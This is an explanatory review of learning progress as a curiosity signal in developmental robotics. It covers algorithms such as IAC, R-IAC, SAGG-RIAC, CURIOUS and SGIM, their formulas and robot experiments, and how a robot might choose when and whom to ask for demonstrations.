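# Learning progress as a curiosity signal in developmental robotics, and as a reward for seeking a teacher's help

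## Robots that learn without a set task, and what a teacher can offer them

Learning progress is the rate at which a learner's performance on an activity improves. Some robots use it as a form of curiosity, estimating how quickly they are improving at various activities and spending their time where improvement is fastest. A robot can also use these estimates to compare practising alone with getting help from someone who already has the skill. Most of this work comes from developmental robotics, where robots start without a set task.

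### Developmental robotics

Developmental robotics studies how a robot might acquire skills over a long period, as children do. *Developmental Robotics*, an overview of the field, describes learning that is cumulative, grows steadily more complex, and comes from both exploring the world and interacting with people. Researchers usually start from a theory in developmental psychology, neuroscience or linguistics, turn it into a program, and run it on a robot.

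In 1950, Alan Turing proposed that engineers write a program to simulate a child's mind and then educate it. *The intrinsic motivation of reinforcement and imitation learning for sequential tasks* (Nguyen, 2024) presents developmental robotics as a way of taking up that suggestion. The field also draws much of its thinking from two psychologists. Jean Piaget described children building their abilities in stages, on a foundation of moving and sensing. Lev Vygotsky put more weight on other people, and introduced the term "zone of proximal development" for the gap between what children can do alone and what they can do with help from an adult or a more capable peer.

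Law, Shaw and colleagues (2014), in *A psychology based approach for longitudinal development in cognitive robotics*, took the humanoid robot iCub through a sequence of such stages. They used 15 of its 53 independently movable joints and gave it no goals and no prior control of its limbs. Anything the robot had not predicted, such as an object in a new place or a posture it had never reached, received a high "excitation" value, which faded with time and repetition. The robot attended to whatever had the highest value and responded with random movements, known as motor babbling. If a movement seemed to bring the stimulus back, the robot repeated it, and if the effect recurred, the robot stored the pairing of movement and stimulus. It progressed from uncontrolled babbling to looking at objects, reaching for them and moving them about.

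The researchers partly determined the order of the stages by imposing limits on the robot that infants get from their bodies. They based these constraints on a timeline of infant development they had drawn up. One-month-old babies lack the muscle tone to move their heads much, for instance, so their plan restricted the robot's head movement at first. Three-month-olds lock the elbow when they reach, and a robot that does the same has fewer joints to learn to control at once.

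### Why such a robot has no reward to follow

Machines that learn by trial and error mostly use reinforcement learning. The learner acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward over time. Nobody tells it which action was right. The rule it uses to pick actions is called its policy. In the robot studies relevant here, a policy is often a single movement described by a list of numbers.

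Rewards are easy to define in a board game, because the rules determine who won. In *Socially Guided Intrinsic Motivation for Robot Learning of Motor Skills*, Nguyen and Oudeyer (2018) point out that an engineer must write a new reward function for each new task a robot learns, and that a robot in a home faces needs that keep changing. Nguyen therefore starts from a "non-rewarding environment", where the robot moves and its surroundings change, but it receives no score.

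Even a well-chosen reward can be useless to a beginner. In *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Oudeyer (2018) describes a humanoid robot with a joystick within reach. The joystick drives a toy crane that can push a ball beyond the robot's grasp. Suppose an engineer wants the ball to roll forward fast and rewards its forward speed. Standard reinforcement learning makes small changes to a movement and keeps those that earn more, so it needs some reward above zero to start from. Here almost every movement earns exactly zero, because most never touch the joystick. A simple reach takes several dozen numbers to specify, so finding the right combination by chance would take far too long.

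A more generous reward may make matters worse. Oudeyer's example is a baby of eight or nine months who has seen a box of sweets on top of the kitchen furniture. Rewarding the baby for getting closer would leave it at the foot of the furniture, reaching upwards and unable to get any further. The baby does better to forget the sweets and play. Some months later, when it can walk and push chairs around, the sweets are much easier to reach.

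The robot with the crane also learned indirectly. It set itself many kinds of goals (move the hand left, push the joystick along some path, shift the crane) and favoured the ones it was currently getting better at. It began with its own hand, then moved on to the joystick and from there to the crane. Within a few hours it could move the ball, although nobody had singled out the ball as important.

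In this literature, an *outcome* is the measurable effect of an action on the world, such as where a ball ends up. A *goal* is an outcome that the learner has set itself to produce. *Competence* is how well the learner can currently reach a goal, measured for example by its success rate or by how close the ball comes to the target. A learner that sets its own goals can score each attempt by how far it fell short and then use reinforcement learning as usual, but it still needs a way to choose between goals.

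### Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation

Psychologists call this kind of self-directed activity intrinsically motivated. *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations* (Ryan and Deci, 2000) defines intrinsic motivation as doing an activity for the satisfaction of the activity itself, and extrinsic motivation as doing it for some separate result. A student who does homework out of curiosity is intrinsically motivated. A student who does it for fear of punishment is extrinsically motivated, and so is one who does it willingly because it will help her career. Experimenters often measure intrinsic motivation by leaving people alone with a task and some distractions, once they have no outside reason to do the task, and timing how long they spend on it. Praise for good performance tends to increase that time. The paper also cites a meta-analysis in which nearly every kind of expected, tangible reward for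 performance reduced intrinsic motivation.

Intrinsic motivation in a machine does not involve enjoyment. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, counts a reward as intrinsic if the agent can compute it from its own observations alone. Roboticists also use "competence" to mean a measurement, whereas Ryan and Deci (2020), in *Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation from a self-determination theory perspective*, use it to mean a feeling of mastery.

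A robot that asks a person for help and then scores the result by its own improvement is still following an intrinsic reward, because the machine definition does not require the learner to be alone. Learning without a set task has a drawback, though. According to *From Language to Drives* (2026), designers in most developmental approaches hard-code the robot's high-level purposes or provide them in structured form, and it is unclear how a purpose expressed in ordinary language could enter the system without disrupting its learning.

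### Learning tennis alone

*Active Choice of Teachers, Learning Strategies and Goals* (Nguyen and Oudeyer, 2018) uses tennis to illustrate what the robot has to learn. A player's *forward model* maps an action to its outcome, such as a swing to where the ball will bounce. The *inverse model* maps a desired outcome to an action that produces it, so players need it to place a shot. The inverse model is more awkward because many different swings can send the ball to the same spot, though the player needs only one that works.

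In symbols, let $\theta$ be the numbers that describe a swing, $\tau$ a point on the court, and $M(\theta)$ the point where the ball really lands after swing $\theta$. The inverse model $L^{-1}$ proposes a swing for every target. The distance $J(\tau, M(\theta))$ between the target and the actual bounce measures how badly a swing misses. The learner tries to minimise

$$I = \int_{\tau \in T} P(\tau)\, J\big(\tau,\, M(L^{-1}(\tau))\big)\, d\tau ,$$

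which is the average miss over the set $T$ of all targets, with a weight $P(\tau)$ for how often each target comes up or how much it matters. The learner does not know $P$ at the outset, and it can find out about $M$ only by hitting balls or watching others hit them. Because the integral covers the whole court, perfecting one shot does little to reduce it. The player has to spread practice over many targets, and some of them will repay the effort far more than others.

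In *goal babbling*, a robot practises by choosing targets and trying to reach them, much as a tennis player alone on a court picks a spot, swings, and sees where the ball bounces. Each shot shows the player where one swing sends the ball, so even a miss is useful. If a ball meant for the far corner drops just over the net, the player has learned how to hit a drop shot. Choosing targets is usually more efficient than trying swings at random, because a bounce point takes two numbers to describe and a swing may take dozens.

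A coach can give the player information about the movement, by demonstrating a backhand or by holding her arm and guiding it through the stroke. The coach can also give her information about the outcome, by telling her to hit the right-hand corner with whatever shot she likes.

### What trials and demonstrations each lack

Practice without a teacher is called *autonomous exploration*. Its main limit is time, because a physical robot can make only so many movements in a day. Early curiosity methods chose movements directly and worked in spaces of up to about 15 dimensions, according to Nguyen and Oudeyer in their paper on motor skills. Goal babbling extended this to simulated or real bodies with several dozen dimensions. The robot must still sample each neighbourhood densely to tell impossible outcomes from learnable ones, and this gets harder with every added dimension. The world is also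 open-ended, so no robot could explore all of it in a lifetime, however good its sense of what is interesting.

*Socially guided exploration* is learning from another agent's demonstrations or advice. A good demonstration can spare a robot a great deal of searching, but teachers run out of patience, cover only a few cases, and leave whole areas untouched. Their demonstrations may also be ambiguous or clumsy. According to Nguyen and Oudeyer, these limits are why most studies up to the early 2010s had taught a robot only a few movements.

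Collections of demonstrations have since become much larger. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, covers models trained on web material and recordings from many kinds of robot. Larger collections help with variety, but less with the mismatch between bodies. Video of people at work shows how hands move and how objects tend to respond, but not what a particular robot can reach or how much force its motors can apply. The monograph advises treating a demonstration as prior information about the goal and the structure of the action, and expecting that the robot will still have to practise in its own body.

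Self-exploration and teaching partly make up for each other's weaknesses. From one demonstration, the robot can learn that it is able to reach a part of the space that random movements would hardly ever find. It can then practise variations and reach neighbouring goals that the teacher never showed. The teacher need not be very good, because the robot uses the demonstration as a starting point and can improve on it. Nguyen and Oudeyer expect self-exploration alone to give a broad repertoire slowly, and teaching alone to give a narrow one quickly.

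### Copying the movement or copying the result

A learner can use a demonstration in different ways. In *mimicry*, it copies the teacher's movement without regard to its purpose. In *emulation*, it tries to produce the teacher's result with its own movements. Some authors reserve "imitation" for reproducing both the movement and the result, but in robotics the word usually covers all three. A player who mimics her coach's serve may land the ball somewhere else. If she emulates it, she aims for the spot where the coach's ball landed, and may get there with a quite different stroke.

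Mimicry runs into the *correspondence problem*, the difficulty of copying a movement made by a different body. A coach may be taller than the player or hold the racket in the other hand. A person and a robot differ far more, because their joints differ in number, range and strength, and the robot may be physically unable to repeat what it saw. It then has to make the closest movement it can, and a small difference in movement can cause a large difference in outcome.

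Emulation avoids this, since a spot on the court is the same for everybody. But the learner must already know enough movements to work with, so telling a beginner to hit the right-hand corner doesn't help much. Nguyen and Oudeyer therefore wanted their robot to have both kinds of information, with demonstrated movements to build up a repertoire early and demonstrated outcomes to widen the range of goals.

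### What, how, when and whom to imitate

Researchers commonly divide the design of an imitating robot into four questions: what to imitate, how, when, and whom. The "what" question asks whether the robot should copy the teacher's movement or its outcome and, for longer tasks, what steps the teacher would divide the work into. The "how" question is about the way the teacher conveys information, which can be by performing the action, giving verbal advice, giving rewards, or labeling the robot's attempts as good or bad.

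Robot learning systems differ in when the teacher helps. Some use a demonstration at every attempt, regardless of what the learner finds hard or whether the teacher is free. Others receive a batch of examples at the start and then practise alone, so they have no support if circumstances change later. In a third approach, the teacher steps in after seeing a mistake, which requires constant supervision. Nguyen and Oudeyer favour letting the learner decide when to ask for help, because it then arrives when the learner needs it and the teacher does not have to watch.

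A robot with more than one possible teacher, as it would have in any household, must choose whom to ask. Teachers are rarely good at everything. A tennis coach may have an excellent serve and a poor backhand, for example. The robot therefore has to learn what each teacher is good at, because if it settles on a single best teacher, it will get bad advice on some of its goals.

Designers have usually answered these questions before the robot starts. In *active imitation learning*, the learner answers some or all of them while learning. Nguyen finds that most work of this kind has dealt with what and how to imitate, and that only a few systems let the learner decide when and whom to imitate. She treats every way of collecting data as a *strategy*. Practising alone, mimicking a particular teacher and emulating that teacher are three separate strategies, so asking for help is one option among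 several.

The robot still needs a common scale for comparing its options, such as practising alone or asking a teacher for help. A tennis player with a free afternoon faces a similar choice. She can practise her serve or book a lesson, and if she books one, she has to choose the coach and the stroke. She can judge by experience, advice or mood. The robot gets no score from its surroundings to compare these choices, so it must use a signal it can measure in its own performance.

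## How learning progress is turned into a curiosity signal

A robot that predicts the results of its own movements can always measure how wrong each prediction was, without a teacher or a score. Several curiosity signals use this error, and they lead a robot to practise very different things.

### Novelty, prediction error and progress

A novelty signal rewards a learner for encountering something unfamiliar. Law and colleagues' iCub worked roughly this way, since its interest in an object faded with repetition. An error signal rewards the learner for situations it predicts badly, on the assumption that it still has something to learn there. A progress signal rewards it for situations where its predictions are improving.

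Suppose the tennis player tries to predict where her shots will land and where the wind will drop a leaf. She already predicts her soft forehand well and is getting better at predicting her backhand, but she can't yet predict a topspin serve. The errors below are invented averages, in metres, over successive blocks of ten attempts.

| Activity | Attempts 1–10 | 11–20 | 21–30 | 31–40 | Fall in error between the last two blocks |
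|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft forehand (mastered) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Backhand (learnable) | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Topspin serve (too hard for now) | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Leaf in the wind (pure noise) | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |

Suppose a learner has tried every available activity forty times, including practicing her backhand and predicting the path of a leaf. If her curiosity signal is error, she keeps watching the leaf, because her error there never falls. A novelty signal based on how often she has tried each activity gives her no preference, since she has tried them all equally often. One based on how little a sight resembles earlier ones also favors the leaf, which takes a new path each time. A learning progress signal leads her to practice her backhand, where her error is falling, and lets her move on once it levels off.

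The serve and the leaf both show zero progress, so she cannot use these numbers to tell them apart. She would have to try the serve again later, with better control of the racket, to find that its error had begun to fall. This is why the algorithms described below all make some choices at random.

Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, note that seeking prediction error is efficient when the learner can in principle predict everything and the noise is the same everywhere. An ordinary room does not meet these conditions. Their error-seeking robot might keep running into a wall at speed because it cannot predict how it will bounce. In an earlier report, *The Playground Experiment*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues (2004) gave the example of a television showing "snow", which would hold such a robot's attention for hours.

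### Schmidhuber's before-and-after comparison

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a progress signal in 1991, in a paper called *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*. As Oudeyer and colleagues describe it, the reward is the difference between two errors on the same situation $x$, one from before the learner experiences it and one from after:

$$r(x) = e_{\text{before}}(x) - e_{\text{after}}(x).$$

The reward is positive if the experience improved the learner's prediction. If $x$ is already familiar, or is noise that a slow learner cannot fit, the two errors are about equal and the reward is close to zero. In a simulated grid world with four possible actions, this signal sped up learning even when parts of the grid were pure noise.

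The formula is hard to apply to a robot. With continuous sensor readings, a robot never meets exactly the same situation twice, and a single before-and-after comparison depends heavily on chance. The formula also assumes a slow learner. If the robot memorises each example, it has no error left afterwards, so the reward equals the error it started with and the robot again seeks out the situations it predicts worst.

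Averaging recent errors reduces the effect of chance, but it misleads a robot that switches activities. Suppose the tennis player spends ten minutes on the leaf and then hits soft forehands. Her average error drops from 5.0 to 0.2 metres although she has learned nothing, and this apparent gain of 4.8 metres is larger than her real gain of 0.7 on the backhand. A robot in front of the snowy television could collect the same false reward by opening and closing its eyes, because a black image is perfectly predictable.

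### Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity

Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner's algorithm, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity (IAC), compares the robot's errors only with its earlier errors in similar situations. The robot works out for itself which situations are similar.

At each step the robot combines its sensor readings $S(t)$ and motor settings $M(t)$ into one list of numbers and predicts its next sensor readings, $\tilde S(t+1)$. In their experiments it did this from memory, by finding the most similar situation it had stored and expecting the same result. When the real readings arrive, it records the squared error

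$$e(t+1) = \lVert S(t+1) - \tilde S(t+1)\rVert^2 .$$

The robot stores each experience in a *region*, a group of neighbouring situations that share one progress estimate. At first a single region covers everything. When a region holds a set number of examples (50 in the 2004 version), the robot splits it in two at a value of one sensor or motor, chosen to make the results on each side as uniform as possible. Each half gets its own predictor, inherits the past errors that belong to it, and splits again when it fills up, so the regions become smallest where the robot has spent the most time.

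To measure progress in a region, the robot averages its latest errors there and compares the result with the same average taken a little earlier. Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *Discovering Communication*, give the calculation with a smoothing length $\theta$, typically 25, and a delay $\tau$, typically 15:

$$\langle e(t+1)\rangle = \frac{1}{\theta+1}\sum_{i=0}^{\theta} e(t+1-i),$$

$$L(t+1) = \langle e(t+1-\tau)\rangle - \langle e(t+1)\rangle .$$

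$L$ is the *prediction progress*, which measures learning progress as the fall in the learner's prediction error. Only visits to the region count as time steps, so a robot that goes back to biting after an hour of looking around compares its biting with its earlier biting. The two averages each cover 26 errors and share 11 of them, which cancel, so $L$ depends on the newest 15 and the oldest 15 of the last 41 errors. If the error falls steadily by 0.01 per attempt, $L$ is 0.15.

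The robot then uses $L$ as its reward, $r(t) = L(t)$. A full reinforcement learner would maximise the expected sum of future rewards,

$$E\Big\{\sum_{t \ge t_n} \gamma^{\,t-t_n}\, r(t)\Big\},$$

where $t_n$ is the present and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. To keep the behaviour easy to interpret, Oudeyer and colleagues had the robot look only one step ahead. It lists some possible movements, finds the region each would fall into, and takes that region's latest $L$ as the reward to expect. It usually makes the movement with the highest expected reward, but about 35% of the time it picks one at random. A robot that looks one step ahead will not put up with a dull stretch to reach something interesting beyond it.

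The 2007 paper first simulated a two-wheeled robot in a room with a toy that responded to the pitch of the robot's sounds. The robot had to predict its distance from the toy. One range of pitches made the toy move at random, another made it stop, and a third made it jump to the robot. After about 250 random steps, the robot concentrated on the sounds that made the toy jump, where the distance was easiest to predict. It then shifted to the sounds that made the toy stop, where the distance depended on the robot's wheel speeds. It mostly avoided the random range.

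Over 100 repetitions, the IAC robot learned the harder but learnable range about 2.6 times faster than a robot acting at random. For roughly the first 3,000 actions, though, the random robot was ahead, because it was already sampling the harder range while the IAC robot was focused on the easy one.

### The robot dog on the play mat

In the Playground Experiment, researchers put a Sony AIBO robot dog on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could bash. It could turn its head, swing a front leg, and crouch and bite, but not walk. Five numbers described each action: two for the direction of the head, two for the strength and angle of the bash, and one for the depth of the crouch. Three yes-or-no sensors registered whether an object was in view, whether something was in the robot's mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of it. The robot had to predict these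 three readings, and began with no information about which actions worked on which toy. Everything on the mat came to rest between actions, so each result depended only on the latest action.

In the run that Oudeyer and colleagues describe in detail, the robot at first acted at random, mostly with no effect. Then it stopped biting and bashing and just looked around. Next it bit in all directions, whether or not there was anything to bite, and after that it bashed in the same way. After spending some time looking around one of the toys, it began to bite the right toy often and successfully, and finally to bash the right one. In the run from the 2004 report, well-aimed bites and bashes were 30 times as frequent during some periods as under random action.

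Each run on the real robot took nearly a day, and the researchers do not give the number of runs. To get statistics, they recorded several thousand of the robot's actions, trained a model of the mat on them, and ran IAC in that simulation 200 times. The robot reached a period of regular successful biting in every simulated run, and of regular successful bashing in 78% of them. In 34% of runs it went through the full sequence, in which it first just looked, and had a period of badly aimed biting or bashing before it got each one right.

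Nobody programmed this order or rewarded the robot for a successful bite. But the order partly reflects the designers' choice of actions, sensors and toys, since looking is specified by two numbers, biting by three and bashing by four. The researchers identified the stages from peaks in graphs of the robot's activity. They compared its behaviour only with random action, so a robot seeking novelty on the same mat might have gone through similar stages.

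### The robot that vocalised at another robot

Oudeyer and Kaplan then placed a second AIBO, which they called the "adult", out of the first one's reach. Whenever the learning robot made a sound while looking towards the adult, the adult repeated it at a lower pitch. The learner now controlled seven numbers, including the pitch and length of its own sounds, and predicted five sensor readings, including the pitch and length of any sound it heard. The learner had no social drive, and its program did not distinguish the adult from the toys.

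After a short random phase, the learner concentrated on one kind of action at a time, often aimed at the wrong thing. For instance, it tried to bite the adult and barked at the cloth elephant ear, which it could bite. Then it learned to bite and bash the right objects. In the last stage it spent much of its time vocalising towards the adult and listening to the replies. Oudeyer and Kaplan think this came last because the pitch and length of a sound vary continuously, which makes them harder to predict than a yes-or-no reading.

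They ran "several" experiments of about half a day each, without giving a number, and report that most ended with a focus on vocal exchange. They present the set-up as a metaphor for thinking about development, not as a model of how children learn to talk. They acknowledge that vocalising could have only one effect on this mat, an answer from the adult. The experiment is relevant to robots that might one day ask for help because it shows that prediction progress can draw a learner to another agent if that agent's responses are learnable. It does not show that the learner gained a skill from the exchange. Because the reward came from improving predictions, it would fade once the replies became predictable.

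### A more robust version

Except when it acts randomly, a robot using IAC always goes to the region with the highest progress. If it splits a promising region in two, it tends to practise in only one half, even when the other is just as good. It also practises in smaller and smaller areas because the regions keep shrinking. Baranes and Oudeyer (2009) made four changes to address these problems in *R-IAC* (the R stands for "robust").

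They measured progress over the last $\zeta$ errors in a region, 50 in their experiments, by setting the older half against the newer half:

$$LP_n = \frac{1}{\zeta}\Big(\sum_{\text{older half}} e_i - \sum_{\text{newer half}} e_i\Big).$$

The robot then chooses region $n$ with a probability that depends on its progress:

$$P_n = \frac{LP_n - \min_i LP_i}{\sum_i \left(LP_i - \min_j LP_j\right)} .$$

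Regions with similar learning progress get similar amounts of practice. Subtracting the lowest progress value from every region's value keeps the selection probabilities from going negative when errors are rising in some region.

Baranes and Oudeyer also kept the parent regions after each split, so that the robot tracks progress at several scales and a bad split does less harm. They changed where regions are split, choosing the point that makes the progress of the two halves as different as possible. Their last change brought back, in a safe form, some preference for actions with high prediction error. In 10% of choices, the robot picks a region by its progress and then the action within it whose outcome it expects to predict worst. In 60%, it picks a region by its progress and then a random action within it. The remaining 30% of actions are random.

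The test of R-IAC used a simulated two-jointed arm with a one-pixel camera at its tip, inside a painted room. The front wall had a checkerboard pattern that grew finer from left to right, the ceiling showed random noise, and the other surfaces were plain white. The R-IAC arm concentrated on the checkerboard, starting with the coarse end, and avoided the noise and the blank walls. Over 30 runs with each method, R-IAC's predictions were more accurate than IAC's, and its lead over IAC was larger than IAC's lead over random movement.

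A second simulated robot, with a camera on one hand, could see either its other hand or randomly drifting clouds. With R-IAC, it spent about three times as much time with the camera near its other hand as it did with IAC or random movement. IAC was only slightly better than random movement. Both algorithms used prediction progress, so R-IAC's advantage came from how it defined its regions and chose among them.

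### From prediction progress to competence progress

In IAC and R-IAC, the robot explores its movements, many of which may have the same effect. Baranes and Oudeyer (2013) point out in *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots* that such a robot can learn ten ways to push a ball forward instead of learning to push it in ten directions. Their algorithm, SAGG-RIAC (SAGG stands for Self-Adaptive Goal Generation), applies the method to goals that the robot sets itself. It divides possible outcomes, such as the points a hand might reach, into regions and tracks competence in each region instead of prediction error.

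For a reaching arm they defined competence as

$$\Gamma = -\frac{D(y_g, y_f)}{D(y_{\text{start}}, y_g)},$$

where $D$ is distance, $y_g$ the goal, $y_f$ the point where the hand finished and $y_{\text{start}}$ the point where it began. A perfect reach scores 0. A hand that sets out for a point 40 centimetres away and finishes 10 centimetres from it scores −0.25. If it ends up further from the goal than it began, it scores −1, the lowest possible value.

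*Competence progress* is the change in competence over recent attempts. SAGG-RIAC uses its size and ignores its sign, which makes it an *absolute learning progress*. For the last $\zeta$ goals attempted in a region,

$$A = \frac{1}{\zeta}\left|\sum_{\text{older half}} \Gamma_j - \sum_{\text{newer half}} \Gamma_j\right| .$$

When the robot has tried a set number of goals in a region, it splits that region in two at the point where the values of $A$ on the two sides differ most, with a preference for parts of similar size. In about 70% of cases, it picks a region with a probability that rises with $A$ and sets itself a random goal there. In 20%, it picks a goal from anywhere. In the remaining 10%, it picks a region based on $A$ and returns to the neighbourhood of the goal it did worst on.

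Choosing goals at random is a strong baseline for competence progress, because goal babbling is already efficient. Baranes and Oudeyer compared the two on simulated arms, with 15 runs of each method and 100 test targets. The arms chose goals from an area more than nine times the size of the area they could reach. With 15 joints and 200,000 small movements, the arm that chose goals by competence progress ended significantly closer to the targets (p = 0.002) than arms that used random goals, random movements, or movements chosen by prediction progress. With 7 joints, the arm that chose random goals needed the whole run to catch up with the one that made random movements, because it spent so much effort on places it could not reach. Choosing goals by competence progress avoided most of that wasted effort.

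They also made the area larger. When it was 100 times the size of the part the robot could reach, SAGG-RIAC was the only method that learned efficiently. At 400 times, it did worse than random movement, because the robot had to find the small reachable part by chance before it could measure any progress. They concluded that a person still has to set approximate limits on the robot's goals.

A robot that misses one goal can still learn about another. Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer (2017), in *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning*, define a goal as a scoring rule that the robot can apply to any attempt, including those already in its memory. If the goal is to move a ball by a displacement $d_g$ and the ball moves by $d$, the score could be $e^{-\lVert d_g - d\rVert^2}$, which is 1 if the ball moves exactly as intended and gets closer to 0 as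 the error grows. The score can also favour staying away from walls or saving energy.

### Why forgetting should count

A robot rewarded only for improvement has little reason to return to a skill it is losing, because its progress there is negative. Baranes and Oudeyer rewarded the absolute value of progress so that the robot would return, for example after part of its body breaks. However, this can also draw the robot to impossible goals. Early in one arm experiment, some regions combined a small reachable strip with a large unreachable area. Average competence in these regions began high and then fell as the arm kept failing. Because this fall counted as progress, the arm chose almost nothing but impossible goals for a while, though this did help it map the limits of its reach.

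Forgetting is a particular problem when one neural network learns several skills, since training on one can damage another. Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018), in *CURIOUS*, trained a single network to control a simulated robot arm in front of two cubes. The arm could practise four activities: reaching a point, pushing a cube, picking one up and placing it, and stacking one on the other. In about 10% of episodes it tested itself on a random activity, without the random variation it normally added to its movements, and recorded success or failure. Its competence $C_i$ at activity $i$ was its success rate over the last $l$ self-tests, and its progress was the change from the $l$ tests before those:

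$$LP_i(n) = C_i(n) - C_i(n-l).$$

### Choosing what to practise as a bandit problem

Colas and colleagues treat the choice of activity as a *multi-armed bandit*, a standard problem in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts. She must divide her money between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might turn out to be better. In their version, each machine, or arm, is an activity, and the reward is absolute learning progress. An arm could also be a way of practising. The rewards change over time, because an activity stops producing learning progress once the learner has mastered it, and one that produced none can start to when the learner is ready for it.

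With $N$ activities, the learner chooses activity $i$ with probability

$$p_i = \varepsilon \cdot \frac{1}{N} + (1-\varepsilon)\cdot\frac{|LP_i|}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} |LP_j|} .$$

The learner spreads the random share, $\varepsilon$, evenly over all activities and divides the rest of its practice in proportion to absolute progress. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and the success rates of four activities have changed by 0, +0.3, −0.1 and 0. The learner then gives them 5%, 65%, 25% and 5% of its practice. The third activity, which the learner is forgetting, gets extra practice because progress is measured as an absolute value. The two whose success rates have not changed get just enough practice for the learner to notice if that changes.

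In the run that Colas and colleagues show in detail, the arm learned to reach, then to push, then to pick and place, and then to stack. At around 80,000 episodes, its success at picking and placing fell for no obvious reason. The drop raised the absolute value of its learning progress on that activity, and the arm practised the activity more.

The researchers could not cause forgetting on demand, so they simulated a faulty sensor. They trained the arm on reaching, picking and placing, and pushing each of the two cubes, then shifted the perceived position of the second cube. Over 10 trials of each method, the arm that followed absolute progress regained 95% of its earlier performance in 43,000 episodes on average, compared with 78,000 for an arm that chose activities at random. Absolute progress also determined which past experiences the network trained on, so the gain did not come only from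 better choices of what to practise.

They also added impossible activities, such as pushing cubes that were out of reach. With seven of these alongside four possible ones, an arm that chooses at random spends only about 36% of its practice on activities it can learn. The advantage of following progress grew with the number of impossible activities.

Colas and colleagues defined the four activities and their goals by hand, so the arm could only choose among them. They also point out that a success rate averaged over past tests reacts late, so the arm keeps practising some activities after mastering them and is slow to detect when others become learnable. Averaging over fewer tests would shorten the delay, but chance would affect the estimate more.

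## Choosing when, what and whom to imitate: SGIM-D, SGIM-IM and SGIM-ACTS

Colas and colleagues used learning progress to choose between activities, but the same calculation can be used to choose between ways of practising. Sao Mai Nguyen and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer built a family of algorithms on this idea, called Socially Guided Intrinsic Motivation (SGIM), which differ in how much the robot decides. In SGIM-D, the robot learns from demonstrations whenever they arrive. In SGIM-IM, it decides when to ask for a demonstration and whom to ask. In SGIM-ACTS, it also decides whether to copy the teacher's movement or its result, and makes all these choices separately for different goals.

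Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal had already combined a robot's own exploration with human guidance in Socially Guided Exploration (2008), using an expressive robot named Leonardo. As Nguyen and Oudeyer describe it, the robot learned sequences of separate actions, partly by exploring and partly through a dialogue with a person. Its world had few states and few actions, so simple measures of novelty and mastery were enough to guide it. Thomaz and Breazeal were mainly interested in how people and robots interact during teaching. Thomaz had also found that people who teach by giving rewards give more praise than criticism, and often reward what they expect the robot to do next. Nguyen and Oudeyer count these habits among the drawbacks of rewards as a teaching signal. They used demonstrations instead, and worked with movements described by a dozen or more continuous numbers, which a robot cannot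 explore exhaustively.

### Demonstrations at a fixed rhythm: SGIM-D

In SGIM-D (the D stands for demonstration), the robot does not choose when it gets help. It practises alone using SAGG-RIAC, choosing goals in regions where its competence is changing fastest. At regular intervals, a teacher interrupts with a demonstration. The robot briefly copies the movement with small random variations and stores the teacher's result as a possible goal. It then goes back to practising alone, using everything in its memory, including what it learned from the teacher, to choose its next goals.

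Nguyen and Oudeyer tested this on a simulated arm with six joints that held a fishing rod. The robot had to learn to drop the float on any chosen point on the water, so two numbers described each outcome. Each movement was described by 25 numbers, four for the positions of each joint and one for the duration. The fishing line had 30 segments connected by 30 hinges, so the float was hard to control, and the same movement did not always land it in the same place.

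When the robot practised a goal on its own, it first searched its memory for the landing point closest to the target. The further away that point was, the more likely the robot was to try a random movement. Otherwise, it looked for a group of similar movements that had landed near the target and given consistent results, and blended them into a new movement, giving more weight to those that had landed closest. It then improved this movement with the Nelder–Mead method, which keeps a small set of trial movements and repeatedly replaces the worst one.

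Each run lasted 5,000 movements, with a demonstration every 30. Every 1,000 movements, the researchers measured how close the robot could get to 358 test points spread over the part of the water it could reach. They compared SGIM-D with four other ways of learning:

- A robot that only watched the demonstrations and never moved did worst. It had few examples, and its own movements could not exactly match the teacher's.
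- A robot that made random movements did better, although most of them dropped the float near the same central spot.
- SAGG-RIAC without a teacher did clearly better than random movement.
- A robot that spent all its time repeating the latest demonstration with small variations did about as well as SAGG-RIAC.

SGIM-D performed best from the start of the run. Its error was half that of random movement, and by the end it was close to the limit set by the randomness of the simulator. With SGIM-D, the robot covered more of the water than with SAGG-RIAC alone, and reached points both nearer and further away.

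Demonstrations also helped with a weakness of SAGG-RIAC, which has to find the reachable goals by chance before it can measure progress on them. When the researchers repeated the test with a goal area 10,000 times the size, SAGG-RIAC still did better than random movement, but its error rose and it scattered its goals over the whole area. The SGIM-D robot set its goals around the reachable part and remained accurate, so it relied less on a designer to limit its goals.

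The demonstrations came on a fixed schedule. The teaching procedure tracked which parts of the water the robot had explored least, picked one of those at random, and supplied a demonstration from it. A real teacher would have to follow the robot's practice closely to do the same.

### Why the human demonstrations helped

The researchers prepared three sets of demonstrations. Two came from robots that had already learned to fish with SAGG-RIAC. One of these contained movements picked at random from the robots' memories, and the other contained the movements that gave the most consistent results when repeated. For the third set, one of the researchers, who had no experience of fishing, moved a real robot arm by hand while the simulated arm copied the motion, producing 127 demonstrations.

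SGIM-D beat the other methods with all three sets of demonstrations. The consistent robot demonstrations helped more than the random ones, and the human demonstrations helped slightly more than the consistent ones. Nguyen and Oudeyer found this surprising because the human demonstrations were the hardest to copy. The robot had to approximate each recorded joint movement with only four positions, and some of the approximations were poor. A robot that only watched learned less from the human than from the robot teachers.

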